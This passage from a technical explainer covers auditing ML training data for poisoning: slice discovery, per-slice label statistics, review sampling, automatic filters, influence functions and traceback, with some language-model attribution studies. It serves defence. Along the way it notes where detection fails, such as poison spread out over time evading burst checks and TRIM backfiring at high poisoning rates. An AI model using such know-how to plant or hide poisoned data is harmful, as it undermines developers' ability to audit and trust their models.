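These cases are the closest published stand-in for poisoning, though a fairly weak one. Even when 30% of its labels are wrong, a subclass has only about 0.43 false labels for every true one, slightly below the lowest poisoning rate Jagielski and colleagues tested. The benchmark also assumes that training and test data come from the same source, so some of the labels used in the search may be wrong too. An auditor with a trusted test set would have cleaner labels and, after a strong attack, more errors to find.

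### What people conclude from the slices

A program may return 20 photographs that belong together, but a person still has to work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five of those objects, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. They produced 60 slices, 20 each from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked misclassified photographs at random.

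Fifteen students with experience in machine learning each looked at 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 photographs with the model's errors marked. They described the group they thought the model was failing on and selected the photographs that fitted their description.

Johnson and colleagues then searched for photographs of the same object that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's recall on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than its recall on the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

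Participants were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even without slice discovery, then, people can guess a real weakness about a third of the time.

Participants' descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 photographs in a slice from either Domino or PlaneSpot. Descriptions that matched at least 15 photographs were no more likely to be correct (60%) than descriptions overall (61%). Three participants looked at each slice, and all three described the same group for only a quarter of the slices.

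### Testing the whole group

Johnson and colleagues suspect that a description can fit a slice well and still mislead, because the search methods favour errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all stop signs, including 30 out of 100 photographed in snow. A program that searches for errors could return 20 of the snowy photographs, made up of 18 that the model missed and only 2 of the 70 it recognised. "The model fails in snow" would fit that slice well, but the model does no worse in snow than elsewhere.

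To avoid this mistake, the auditor has to test the description on all the examples it covers. SemSlicer, the tool by Yang and colleagues, does this for text by asking a language model a yes-or-no question about every example, including those the audited classifier got right. For the description "Muslim", the question is "Is the text related to Muslim?" A person or a language model can refine the wording, and a stronger model can label a few examples to guide the model that answers.

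The auditor compares accuracy on the selected texts with accuracy on the whole dataset. SemSlicer takes about 15 minutes on two GPUs to label 6,000 comments for one slice. Some of its apparent mistakes may come from errors in the reference labels. Yang and colleagues checked 40 comments that the tool had supposedly included by mistake and judged that 24 belonged in the slice.

SemSlicer cannot suggest which group to test, so it works best after a search has produced a candidate. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) involves a person during the search. The program selects errors that may belong together, and an annotator checks whether they do. On several slices of toxic comments, asking the annotator about the examples the program was least sure of gave competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the membership labels. The slices were groups that people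 had already defined, so the experiment doesn't show whether an annotator could recognise a cluster with no obvious meaning. Other methods group test examples by the training records that influenced the model's predictions, which also helps to trace the cause.

### Groups chosen by an attacker

A search of one preprint server in October 2026 found no study that ran slice discovery on deliberately poisoned groups, but the search was too limited to rule one out. Without such a study, auditors have to judge whether slice discovery would find a poisoned group based on how the attacks and the discovery methods work.

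In some ways, a poisoned group should be easier to find than a natural weakness. Label flipping uses a single wrong label, so the model's errors should mostly be of one kind, and Domino's mixture model groups errors of the same kind. A strong attack also makes the slice less likely to contain only the failing part of a healthy group, because if the detector misses 80% of a family, the failing part is most of the family.

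A group that an attacker found by clustering may have no name. Its members lie close together in the attacker's chosen network, but they may be scattered in the auditor's embedding. Jagielski and colleagues got weaker results with clusters from a different network, which suggests that networks can group the same images differently. Searching with two or three unrelated embeddings makes it more likely that the group's members will be close together in at least one of them.

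The auditor can test a group without describing it in words. The rule for membership can be "files closer to this cluster's centre than to any other", provided the auditor fixes the embedding and the centres in advance. A verbal description is more useful when somebody has to collect new examples or search the training records for similar ones.

A search for the ten worst slices might still miss the attacked group and return ten kinds of file that detectors have always handled poorly. Searching instead for slices where loss is higher than it was under an earlier, trusted model excludes many of these familiar weaknesses from the results. Like any test on ordinary files, this search won't reveal a backdoor.

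To avoid mistaking a chance pattern for damage, the auditor should split the trusted examples at random, search one half and test the resulting rules on the other. If an attacked group makes up 0.4% of 10,000 trusted malicious files, it contains about 40 files, and about 20 fall in each half. If the search produces ten slices, the Bonferroni correction on the second half has to cover only ten tests, however many combinations the program tried on the first. With a normal recall of 95%, five misses out of 20 are enough to flag a slice, compared with seven when testing 200 slices. If the rule captures the group accurately, the test has a 99% chance of detecting a fall in recall to 50% and a 76% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. Most of the work is in labelling the files, which takes analysts nearly 1,700 hours for 10,000 files at ten minutes each.

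## Checking the training records, by hand and by filter

Slice tests and slice discovery can show that a model fails on a group, but not whether poison caused the failure. An auditor with access to the training data can look for the poison directly, before training or after a slice has failed. The auditor first computes a few statistics for each slice and each data source. People then read a sample of the records, and an automatic filter can rank or remove records across the whole dataset.

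### Statistics for each slice and source

The auditor can reuse the slices on the test list, as long as the rule that selects them doesn't use the label. If a developer takes malware family names from antivirus verdicts, a poisoned file labelled "harmless" has no family name, so it is missing from the slice the attacker wanted to damage. The auditor should group files by their content instead, for example by clustering similar code.

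In an invented example, a malware family has 200 clean records in a training set of about a million. An attacker adds 100 more files from the family, all labelled "harmless", for a poisoning rate (α) of 0.5.

The simplest check is to compare each label's share of the slice with its share in earlier releases of the dataset. If 1% of the family's records used to be labeled "harmless" by mistake, the share is now 102 out of 300, or 34%. Even ten poisoned records would stand out, because the slice would contain 12 "harmless" labels out of 210 when the auditor expects about two. The probability of getting 12 or more by chance is about two in a million.

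Label shares are much less informative when a slice naturally contains both labels. Suppose a slice has 4,900 files built with a popular installer, half of them harmless. Adding 100 poisoned files raises the harmless share from 50% to 51%, and chance typically moves it by 0.7 points. The comparison also fails for new families, which have no history, and for poison that was already in the earlier releases. Calculating the shares separately for each contributor can help in all these cases. If one account labels the family "harmless" 95% of the time and everyone else does so 1% of the time, somebody should read that account's records.

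The auditor can also look for near-duplicates with conflicting labels. An attacker who collects real files of a family and relabels them will often add close variants of files already in the training set with the correct label. A million records form about 500 billion pairs, so programs first group records by a fingerprint that similar records share, then compare only within each group. Large datasets contain some conflicting pairs even without poisoning, so the auditor should look for slices with an unusually high rate. This check misses poisoned records that have no correctly labeled near-duplicate, and a person still has to decide which label in a pair is wrong.

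Arrival dates can reveal poisoned records that arrived together. If the family's 200 honest records arrived over 50 weeks, about four a week, then 100 extra records in one week are obvious. An attacker who spreads them over the whole period adds only two a week, which is about the normal weekly variation. The total is still about seven standard deviations above what the old rate predicts, so the auditor should count over long periods as well as short ones. A real malware campaign can also cause a burst, so a burst is a reason to read the records, not proof of an attack. Dates inside the files are also worth checking, because the ransomware samples in AVID's case all had the same compile time.

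The last statistic requires a reference model trained only on trusted records. The auditor runs it on the suspect training records and counts how often its predictions differ from their labels. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) relies on the same idea, that a model trained on clean data has a high loss on poisoned records however the attacker made them.

Disagreements between the reference model and the labels are much easier to interpret slice by slice. If the model is right about 95% of all files, it disagrees with roughly 50,000 correct labels in a million, and the poison adds only 95 more disagreements. Within the family, the model disagrees with 10 of the 200 correct labels and 95 of the 100 false ones, which is 35% of the slice, compared with the normal 5%.

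But the reference model must have learned to recognise the family. If the trusted records contain few examples of it, the model may classify the family as harmless, just as the attacker's labels do. The trusted records must also be clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five defences that rely on a clean reference set, all of which failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. One of them performed worse than random selection when a single image among 100 was poisoned.

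The Deep k-NN method does not require trusted records. It compares each record with its k nearest neighbours in a network's representation and flags the record if its label differs from the most common label among those neighbours. At α = 0.5, about two thirds of the labels in the attacked family are true, so the method tends to flag records with false labels. At α = 2, two thirds are false, so it tends to flag records with true labels.

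### How many records people have to read

Some poison only becomes visible when a person examines the record. Suppose a training set of 1,000,000 records contains 100 poisoned ones, and the auditor can afford to review 1,000. At ten minutes each, that takes 167 hours. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes at least one poisoned record is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 9.5\%$$

The auditor could instead divide the data into 200 slices and review five records from each, for the same amount of work. The result then depends on the size of the slice that contains the poison. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned records they see.

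| Where the 100 poisoned records are | Poisoned share | Chance of reviewing at least one | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with a random sample of 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| In a slice of 200 | 50% | 97% | 76% |
| In a slice of 1,000 | 10% | 41% | 23% |
| In a slice of 5,000 | 2% | 9.6% | 4.9% |

Slicing helps only when it concentrates the poison. With 200 slices, the average slice has 5,000 records, and poison in it is no easier to find than by random sampling. An auditor would need to review about 150 records from a slice of 5,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, or about 300 if reviewers recognise only half the poison.

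Narrowing the slice often works better than enlarging the sample. Suppose the slice of 5,000 is a group of malware in which about 1% of honest records are wrongly labelled "harmless". It contains 149 records with that label, of which about 49 are honest mistakes and 100 are poisoned. If reviewers check five of the 149 at random, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one is poisoned, and an 87% chance that they recognise one even if they miss half of the poisoned records they see. This group would stand out in the label statistics because its share of "harmless" labels has tripled from 1% to 3%.

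The share of poison that reviewers recognise depends on the attack. A photograph of a truck labelled "car" is easy to spot, but a malicious program labelled "harmless" may look ordinary until an analyst runs it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the input slightly and keeps the correct label, so a reviewer may see nothing wrong. Han and colleagues report that 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such records. If reviewers recognised only 14% of the poison, the 97% in the table would fall to about 30%.

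The auditor can estimate the recognition rate by secretly adding known bad records to the review queue. If reviewers catch 25 out of 50, the estimate is 50%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. The planted records should resemble the attack the auditor is worried about, because reviewers who catch obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones. Reviewers should also decide on a label before seeing the existing one, because it might influence them.

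### How four automatic filters work

A filter can examine every record, so it doesn't depend on a sample happening to include poisoned ones. Jagielski and colleagues tested four well-known filters against subpopulation attacks. TRIM and SEVER were designed for attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, while activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed for backdoors.

TRIM relies on poisoned records being hard to fit. It trains a model on all n records, ranks them by loss, and keeps the n − m records with the lowest loss, where m is the suspected number of poisoned records. It then trains a new model on the records it kept and ranks all n again, so a record removed in one round can return in the next. This repeats until the selection stops changing or a set number of rounds is reached. A similar method, ILTM, works the same way for the models in these tests.

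SEVER uses gradients instead of losses. A record's gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that record better. Poisoned records tend to pull the parameters in a common direction, so SEVER looks for the direction v in which the gradients g_i vary most and scores each record by

$$s_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where ḡ is the average gradient. It removes the records with the highest scores, trains again and repeats.

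Spectral signatures uses the same formula but replaces the gradient with the model's internal representation of the record. Suppose 95 clean records have the value 0 along v and five poisoned ones have the value 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean records score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 90.25. The method works when poison is the main source of variation along v. If the clean records differ more from each other than from the poisoned ones, as when a class contains several distinct kinds of program, v may describe the difference between those kinds instead.

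Activation clustering also examines the representation, usually in the last hidden layer. For each class, it reduces the representations to a few dimensions and divides the records into two clusters. It treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, assuming that the model computes the same answer differently when a trigger is present. But unless the two clusters are equal in size, one is always smaller, even in a clean class, so the filter needs another rule to avoid removing clean records.

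TRIM and SEVER take a lot of compute because they train a new model in every round. The other two filters need only one trained model and a pass over the data.

### Results against subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned records, which a real auditor would not know, and allowed up to five rounds. The table shows the average target damage, in percentage points, for four of the worst-hit groups in the small face model, with the range in brackets.

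| Poisoning rate (α) | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 (12 to 16) | 2.3 (−7 to 12) | 4.5 (−2 to 13) |
| 1 | 19.0 (14 to 26) | 13.8 (6 to 18) | 9.3 (2 to 21) |
| 2 | 33.0 (24 to 48) | 12.3 (−2 to 26) | 17.5 (17 to 18) |

Both filters reduced the average damage, but neither was reliable for any particular group. At α = 2, TRIM eliminated 48 points of damage in one group but increased it from 24 to 26 points in another. On film reviews, TRIM didn't help the small model and reduced the damage in the large one by only about 8%.

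The two backdoor filters did worse. Each was tested on the worst-hit group in one face model and one review model:

| Data and filter | Poison found | Training set removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
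| Reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Activation clustering found all of the group's roughly 40 poisoned face records, but it removed about 1,800 records in total, a quarter of the training set. Only about 2% of what it removed was poisoned. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to the loss of so much clean data. The 3.4-point improvement is doubtful, because a group of this size would have about 35 test photographs, and 3.4 points is roughly one photograph.

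On reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the records and 13.3% of the poison, slightly less than the 15% expected from random removal. An auditor should always compare a filter with random removal of the same amount of data, since any filter finds more poison if it removes more data.

### How TRIM can remove the honest records

Jagielski and colleagues also show how TRIM can make an attack worse. They created three groups of 20 records each, added 30 records with false labels to one group, and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The poisoned model was biased towards the false label in that group. TRIM then mistook the clean records for poisoned ones, and removing them increased the damage.

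A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model learns one probability for the whole group. With 30 false labels and 20 true ones, it gives the false label a probability of 0.6. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to a record's label, which is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for each poisoned record and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 for each correctly labeled one. TRIM removes the 30 records with the highest loss, so it removes the 20 correctly labeled ones first. If the other two groups are easy to fit, the next ten are poisoned records. The group then has only 20 false labels, and the retrained model gives the false label a probability of 1.

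With ten false labels instead of 30, the honest records would be the majority. The poisoned records would have a loss of 1.10 and the honest ones 0.41, so TRIM would remove exactly the ten poisoned records. In this simple model, TRIM fails once α exceeds 1. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly, because correct labels in neighbouring groups also affect their predictions. That may be why TRIM worked so well on two face groups at α = 2, even though each had twice as many false labels as true ones.

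### Why no automatic filter can always work

Behind these failures is the same limit that makes a trusted test set necessary. Jagielski and colleagues prove it under the following assumptions:

- The data come from k subpopulations that do not overlap, and the learner knows which one each record belongs to.
- There are two possible labels, and the learner assigns a single label to each whole subpopulation.
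- The learner is "locally dependent", which means that it chooses a subpopulation's label using only the labels of the records in it.
- It chooses the label that gives the fewest errors on those records.

Let D be a clean dataset of n records and A(D) the classifier that learner A produces from it. The theorem says that an attacker can always find a set of poisoned records D_p, no larger than n/k, such that for every learner of this kind

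$$\Pr\big(A(D\cup D_p)=A(D)\big)<\tfrac12$$

The attack in the proof adds a copy of the smallest subpopulation with its labels reversed. The learner would receive exactly the same data if the reversed labels were true and the attacker had added the unreversed ones.

When subpopulations differ in size, the attacker usually needs far fewer than n/k poisoned records. In the paper's example, 1,000 records come from five subpopulations, so the general limit n/k is 200, but the smallest subpopulation has an expected share of 1%. It will nearly always have 20 or fewer records, so 20 poisoned records will nearly always be enough. Jagielski and colleagues put the probability of this at over 99.3%, and a direct calculation gives about 99.8%.

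How far this applies to real models is uncertain. Earlier research showed that nearest-neighbour methods, mixture models and some large linear models decide in this local way, and suggested that neural networks do too. But Jagielski and colleagues note that a particular learning method and dataset may behave differently, and in their experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero even at α = 2. The attack in the proof adds as many false labels as the group has records, so the theorem does not rule out filters that stop smaller attacks.

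The carefully annotated validation set is the more useful exception for an auditor, because people labeled it and the auditor can use those labels to tell which half of the group has the right labels. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that "there may be no substitute for careful data analysis".

The proof also assumes that the learner sees only inputs and labels. If all the reversed labels came from one account in one week, the two halves of the group are no longer interchangeable, and an auditor who has the source and date of each record can tell them apart. Developers who discard this information when they merge datasets lose one of the few ways to do this.

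*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and Gallagher, 2025) defines poisoning mathematically and proves that any attack that works can also be detected. It guarantees only that an algorithm can do better than guessing, not that it can identify the poisoned records. The two theorems rest on different definitions, so neither refutes the other, even though their conclusions seem opposite.

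### Honest records from rare groups

A filter can remove clean records from a rare group along with the poison, because both are unusual and hard to fit. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with EPIC, a filter that removes records whose gradients are isolated from the rest. Its main dataset contained photographs of land birds and water birds, most of them against a matching background. EPIC removed clean photographs of water birds on land, the rarest group, at about the same rate as poisoned records.

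They compared the ordinary filter with a version that could not remove records from under-represented groups. On a set of celebrity photographs with a backdoor attack, accuracy on the worst group was 54.8% with the protected version and 40.5% with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 93.9% and 94.0%, so a developer watching that score would not have noticed the difference. On the bird photographs, with a subpopulation attack, worst-group accuracy was 59.1% with the protected version and 55.3% with the ordinary one. This is weaker evidence, since results varied by about 3 points across the three runs.

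EPIC appeared to stop the subpopulation attack completely, but this is little evidence that it can stop a strong attack. The same kind of attack also did almost no damage (0.8%) in another test, where the researchers trained on the poisoned data without giving the poison extra weight.

In that other test, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues examined Just Train Twice, a method for improving results on rare groups. It trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the records the model got wrong. It selected 94.6% of the rarest bird photographs but also 98.2% of the poison. Damage from the subpopulation attack rose from 0.8% to 31.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 66.0%. A developer who finds a weak slice should therefore check its labels before giving extra weight to the records the model gets wrong.

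Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, poisoned records are likely to have a higher loss than honest records from any group. One condition is that the attacker reverses the labels of the group the model finds easiest. Any loss cut-off that selects a rare group will then also select the poison, which explains the problem with Just Train Twice. A filter that ranks records by loss would put the poison at the top of the list, but an auditor who doesn't know how many records are poisoned can't tell where the poison ends and the rare groups begin.

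An auditor should check a filter's false alarms slice by slice. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends evaluating filters within harmless subgroups, because they can exclude legitimate records from an unusual subgroup. A filter that removes only 2% of all records could still remove every honest record of a malware family, causing the failure the attacker wanted.

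### Filter tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests mostly concern attacks other than label flipping in a natural group, but some are relevant to it. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied an attack that, like label flipping, works without a trigger. In a training set of 1,200 records, she replaced the secure Python code in 5% to 20% of the records with insecure code that did the same job, leaving the task descriptions unchanged.

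Spectral signatures did best on the CodeT5+ model with 20% of the records poisoned, where it found a quarter of the poisoned records and half of the records it flagged were poisoned. It flagged about a tenth of the records regardless of how many were poisoned, even when none were. Activation clustering was even less stable. With one choice of settings, it flagged about 61% of a clean dataset.

A tool that searches the code itself for known security flaws did better than both. With 5% poison, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned records and raised 80 false alarms. With 20%, it found 149 of 240 and raised 38 false alarms. Its advantage was that its rules came from outside the dataset, so the attacker couldn't change what it treated as insecure. It wouldn't catch an attack that plants a false belief or a wrong label. Other kinds of language-model data are harder to filter because a response can be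 wrong in many more ways than a label.

Poisoning more records doesn't always make the poison easier for a filter to detect. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-10 in which 10% of the records were poisoned. Activation clustering flagged nothing, probably because the poison made up half of one class and a safety rule restricted the filter to flagging clusters that were clearly in the minority. Spectral signatures had an AUC of 0.545, barely better than chance, and the study could not explain why.

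Han and colleagues took a different approach with SAGE, a filter that starts from a few records an expert has already checked. In their main tests, the expert had confirmed two poisoned images and 20 clean ones, two from each class. SAGE compares every other image with these 22, using a network trained on a separate dataset. It gives the image a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

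Here g_j is 1 if checked image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim(i, j) measures how similar the two images are, and τ sets how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5. After the network is trained, checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

Han and colleagues tested it on three clean-label attacks at three strengths, each with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. Each row gives the lowest and highest averages over the nine settings.

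| Filter | Poisoned images found, out of 500 | Images removed |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 480–500 | 769–995 |
| Deep k-NN | 19–219 | 205–406 |
| Meta-Sift | 24–105 | 1,000 |
| EPIC | 57–481 | 9,190–20,174 |

In its worst settings, EPIC removed about 40% of the data and found only 12% of the poison. SAGE did much better, although 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. It also depended on clean examples from every class. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples without regard to class, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

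These attacks left the labels correct, so the results can't be applied directly to label flipping. SAGE ignores class labels, and a relabelled malware file looks just like a correctly labelled one from the same family. Given two confirmed poisoned files, SAGE would probably flag the whole family. An auditor could instead apply it only to files labelled "harmless", where most members of the family were probably mislabelled by accident or by an attacker. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would take little extra work to add to a manual review after the first poisoned records turn up.

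### Using a filter to choose what people read

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports the best recent figures, for a filter designed for datasets that combine several types of data. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter found an average of 98.4% of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. These results come from the filter's developers and need independent confirmation.

Even a filter this good would be hard to use alone when poison is rare. In the earlier set of a million records with 100 poisoned, a filter with the same rates would flag about 98 poisoned records and 54,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged record in 550 would be poisoned. Deleting every flagged record would remove 5.4% of the data, and could remove a much larger share of some slices.

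The filter could still make a manual review more effective. If the auditor drew the 1,000 records at random from those the filter had flagged, the chance of including at least one poisoned record would rise from 9.5% to about 84%. This assumes that the filter would work as well on 100 poisoned records in a million as it did in its developers' tests. A filter that does no better than random removal, like spectral signatures on film reviews, would not improve this chance.

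Filtering also helps little unless it removes most of the poison. Even with half as many poisoned records as clean ones, the worst-hit group in the large photograph model lost 42.6 points. The developer should therefore set flagged records aside rather than delete them, retrain without them, and run the slice tests again. If a group's recall falls after filtering, the filter may have removed clean records from that group, and the developer can restore them.

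## Tracing a failing group to the records that caused it

Suppose the malware detector from the earlier examples finds only 4 of a family's 20 trusted files instead of the usual 19. Of the family's 300 training records, 100 are falsely labeled "harmless". Those labels are an obvious possible cause, but other problems can produce the same score, and some need a different repair.

### Innocent explanations

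The auditor should first reread the labels of the test examples that failed. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) reports a group of 139 news articles on which a text classifier was only 3% accurate. Most were labeled "science/technology", and the model had classified most of them as "business". The articles were about technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong rather than the model.

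If the test labels are right, three innocent explanations remain:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training records | The detector also does badly on other families with equally few records | An earlier model recognised the same test files after training on no more records of the family |
| Honest labelling errors | The wrong labels come from many contributors at a steady rate | They come from a few accounts or a short period |
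| A change in the inputs | The detector still recognises the family's older files | An earlier model recognises the newer files too |

For a new family, there may be no earlier model to compare with. The auditor could add correctly labelled files and retrain, but a rise in recall wouldn't prove that the family had too few records, because adding 100 such files would also lower the poisoning rate (α) from 0.5 to 0.33.

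Honest labelling errors are the hardest explanation to exclude. With a two-class detector, each record has only one possible wrong label, so honest and malicious errors look the same. Honest errors can also cluster in one group, as they did for degenerative joint disease in the X-ray data that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined. A faulty update to one antivirus engine could mislabel a whole family in a single week. Both kinds of error need correcting, but only evidence of intent would justify treating the contributor as an attacker.

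### Influence functions

Data attribution means estimating which training records caused a given model output. The direct method is to remove one record, retrain the model and measure how its loss on a test example changes. For a million records, that would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

$$I(z',z)=\nabla_\theta L(z';\theta)^{\top}\,H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$$

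Here z′ is a training record, z is a test example, θ stands for the model's parameters and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z; θ) gives the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on z fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the current parameters. Its inverse gives more weight to directions where that loss is nearly flat, because a single record can move the parameters further there.

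Dividing I by the number of training records estimates how much the loss on z would rise if the developer removed z′ and retrained. A negative value means the loss would fall, so z′ makes the model's prediction on z worse.

Suppose a model has one parameter and 1,000 training records. If the gradient is −3 for the training record and 2 for the test example, and H is 4, then I is −3 × 2 / 4 = −1.5. Removing the record should lower the loss on the test example by about 1.5 / 1,000 = 0.0015. The gradients have opposite signs because adjusting the parameter to fit one of the two better makes the model fit the other worse. Training on a malicious file labelled "harmless" tends to raise the loss on correctly labelled test files from the same family.

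For a network with 10 million parameters, H has 100 trillion entries, so programs approximate it or leave it out. TracIn, for example, leaves it out and compares the gradients directly.

The estimates are less reliable for deep networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, that the loss surface is bowl-shaped there, and that removing a record moves the minimum only slightly. A deep network's loss can have many minima, and retraining may lead to a different one.

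In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used influence functions to look for backdoor records in CIFAR-10. Precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

They attribute the poor results to the combined effect of the poisoned records. If 100 records teach the model the same false label, removing one leaves 99, and the model's prediction hardly changes. Each record's estimated influence can then be close to zero even though the group causes the whole failure.

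### InfEmbed: grouping errors by their cause

Wang and colleagues used influence functions to build a slice discovery method called InfEmbed. It groups test examples that the same training records affect in similar ways, even if the examples look different.

The program first compresses each example's gradient into an influence embedding μ, a list of 100 numbers in most of their experiments. Multiplying the embeddings of a training record and a test example, entry by entry, and adding the results gives their approximate influence. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the test examples by embedding. For a failing slice S, the program scores every training record z′ by

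$$\text{score}(z')=\Big(\sum_{z\in S}\mu(z)\Big)^{\top}\mu(z')$$

Wang and colleagues call the records with the most negative scores the slice's opponents. Removing them should reduce the slice's total loss the most. An auditor who already has a failing slice can skip the clustering and start with this list.

On the benchmark by Eyuboglu and colleagues, InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and cause. For mislabelled groups in photographs, precision among the ten highest-ranked examples was 67% for InfEmbed and 60% for Domino. For mislabelled groups in recordings of brain activity, it was 81% for InfEmbed and 90% for Domino. In SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images with planted weaknesses, InfEmbed found 91% of the weaknesses and PlaneSpot found 85%, but InfEmbed also had a higher false discovery rate (15% compared with 7%).

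Wang and colleagues also tested whether InfEmbed could trace a failure to its cause, using hand X-rays from five age groups. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of one age group, but not to the test images. In all three cases, the model failed on that group's test images, and about 80% of the worst slice's opponents were altered training images. This is encouraging, but they altered a whole class, and an attacker might add only a hundred records to a small group.

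Opponents can also be clean records. In ImageNet, the model confused sidewinders with horned vipers, and the slice's opponents were photographs of horned vipers. In a malware audit, a harmless program that uses the same installer as the malware family could rank high for the same reason. The auditor therefore has to read the listed records before treating them as poison.

### Tracing one error back to a group of records

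Shan and colleagues search for groups of poisoned records rather than scoring records one at a time. Their method starts from one input that the model got wrong and the label it gave. It then removes innocent records from suspicion in rounds:

1. For each training record, the program computes the gradient that would push the model towards giving every class equal probability. This estimates how the parameters would change if the model forgot the record.
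2. It divides the records still under suspicion into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. For each cluster, it fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget those records while still fitting the rest of the training set.
4. It checks each copy's confidence in the original wrong answer. If the confidence has not fallen, the program clears that cluster.
5. It divides the remaining records again and stops when it can no longer split them or clear a cluster.

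In one backdoor test on CIFAR-10, the model assigned the wrong answer a probability of about 91% (a loss of 0.09). Forgetting a clean cluster raised that probability to about 98% (a loss of 0.02), while forgetting a poisoned cluster lowered it to about 0.1% (a loss of 6.91).

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, traceback had at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one GPU. In one test, on a backdoored malware detector with 600,000 training records, traceback found 98.2% of the poisoned records with 99.2% precision, while spectral signatures, one of the automatic filters, found 15.1% with 2.1% precision.

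The method can also indicate whether poison caused an error. If the program can't rule out either cluster as the cause in the first round, it treats the error as unrelated to poison. Shan and colleagues tested this on 500 ordinary errors and 2,000 errors caused by altering inputs after training, and the program attributed none of them to poison.

The tests covered backdoors and targeted attacks, not false labels on a natural group. Most of the backdoor tests poisoned 10% of the training set, whereas an attacker who adds 100 records to a million poisons about 0.01%. In a malware detector, correctly labeled harmless files also contribute to the answer "harmless", so forgetting them might lower the model's confidence in that answer and keep the program from ruling them out. Searching only the malware family's records might help with both problems, but Shan and colleagues did not test this.

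They also warn that an attacker could craft an error so that the method traces it to an innocent data provider. A person should therefore check the result against reliable records of where the data came from before accusing anyone. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar approach for identifying malicious devices when many devices train a model together.

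### Attribution in language models

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that the size of a language model's gradient depends heavily on the length of the text, so a ranking of training records can reflect length as well as influence. Its method uses gradients of the model's internal representations instead. The method identified harmful records in mixed fine-tuning sets with nearly 100% precision, but a false statement about one small topic could be harder to find than openly harmful text.

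*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares the cost of ranking all 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Its method, which uses a direction in the model's internal representation, cost about $30. A gradient method cost $320, and asking another language model to judge every pair cost $500. The study checked its attributions by changing the training data and retraining from an intermediate version of the model.

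*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. The team, mostly from the data-curation company DatologyAI, dropped the Hessian and computed gradients for only the last four blocks of a network. This let them process 939,343 fine-tuning records in about an hour on eight GPUs.

One experiment studied models that, after learning to write insecure code, also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. The AUC, here the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model.

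Even the better result would be too weak for finding rare poison in a whole dataset. If the same AUC applied to 100 poisoned records in a million, an average of 135,000 clean records would rank above each poisoned one. Among the family's 200 clean records, an average of 27 would. Attribution is therefore much more useful after a slice test has narrowed the search.

Reddy and colleagues also removed the 20% of records whose gradients best matched unsafe responses, nearly 188,000 in all. Training models on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated attack on their safety training by up to 22%. This supports using gradients to filter data, but it doesn't show which of the removed records caused a particular failure.

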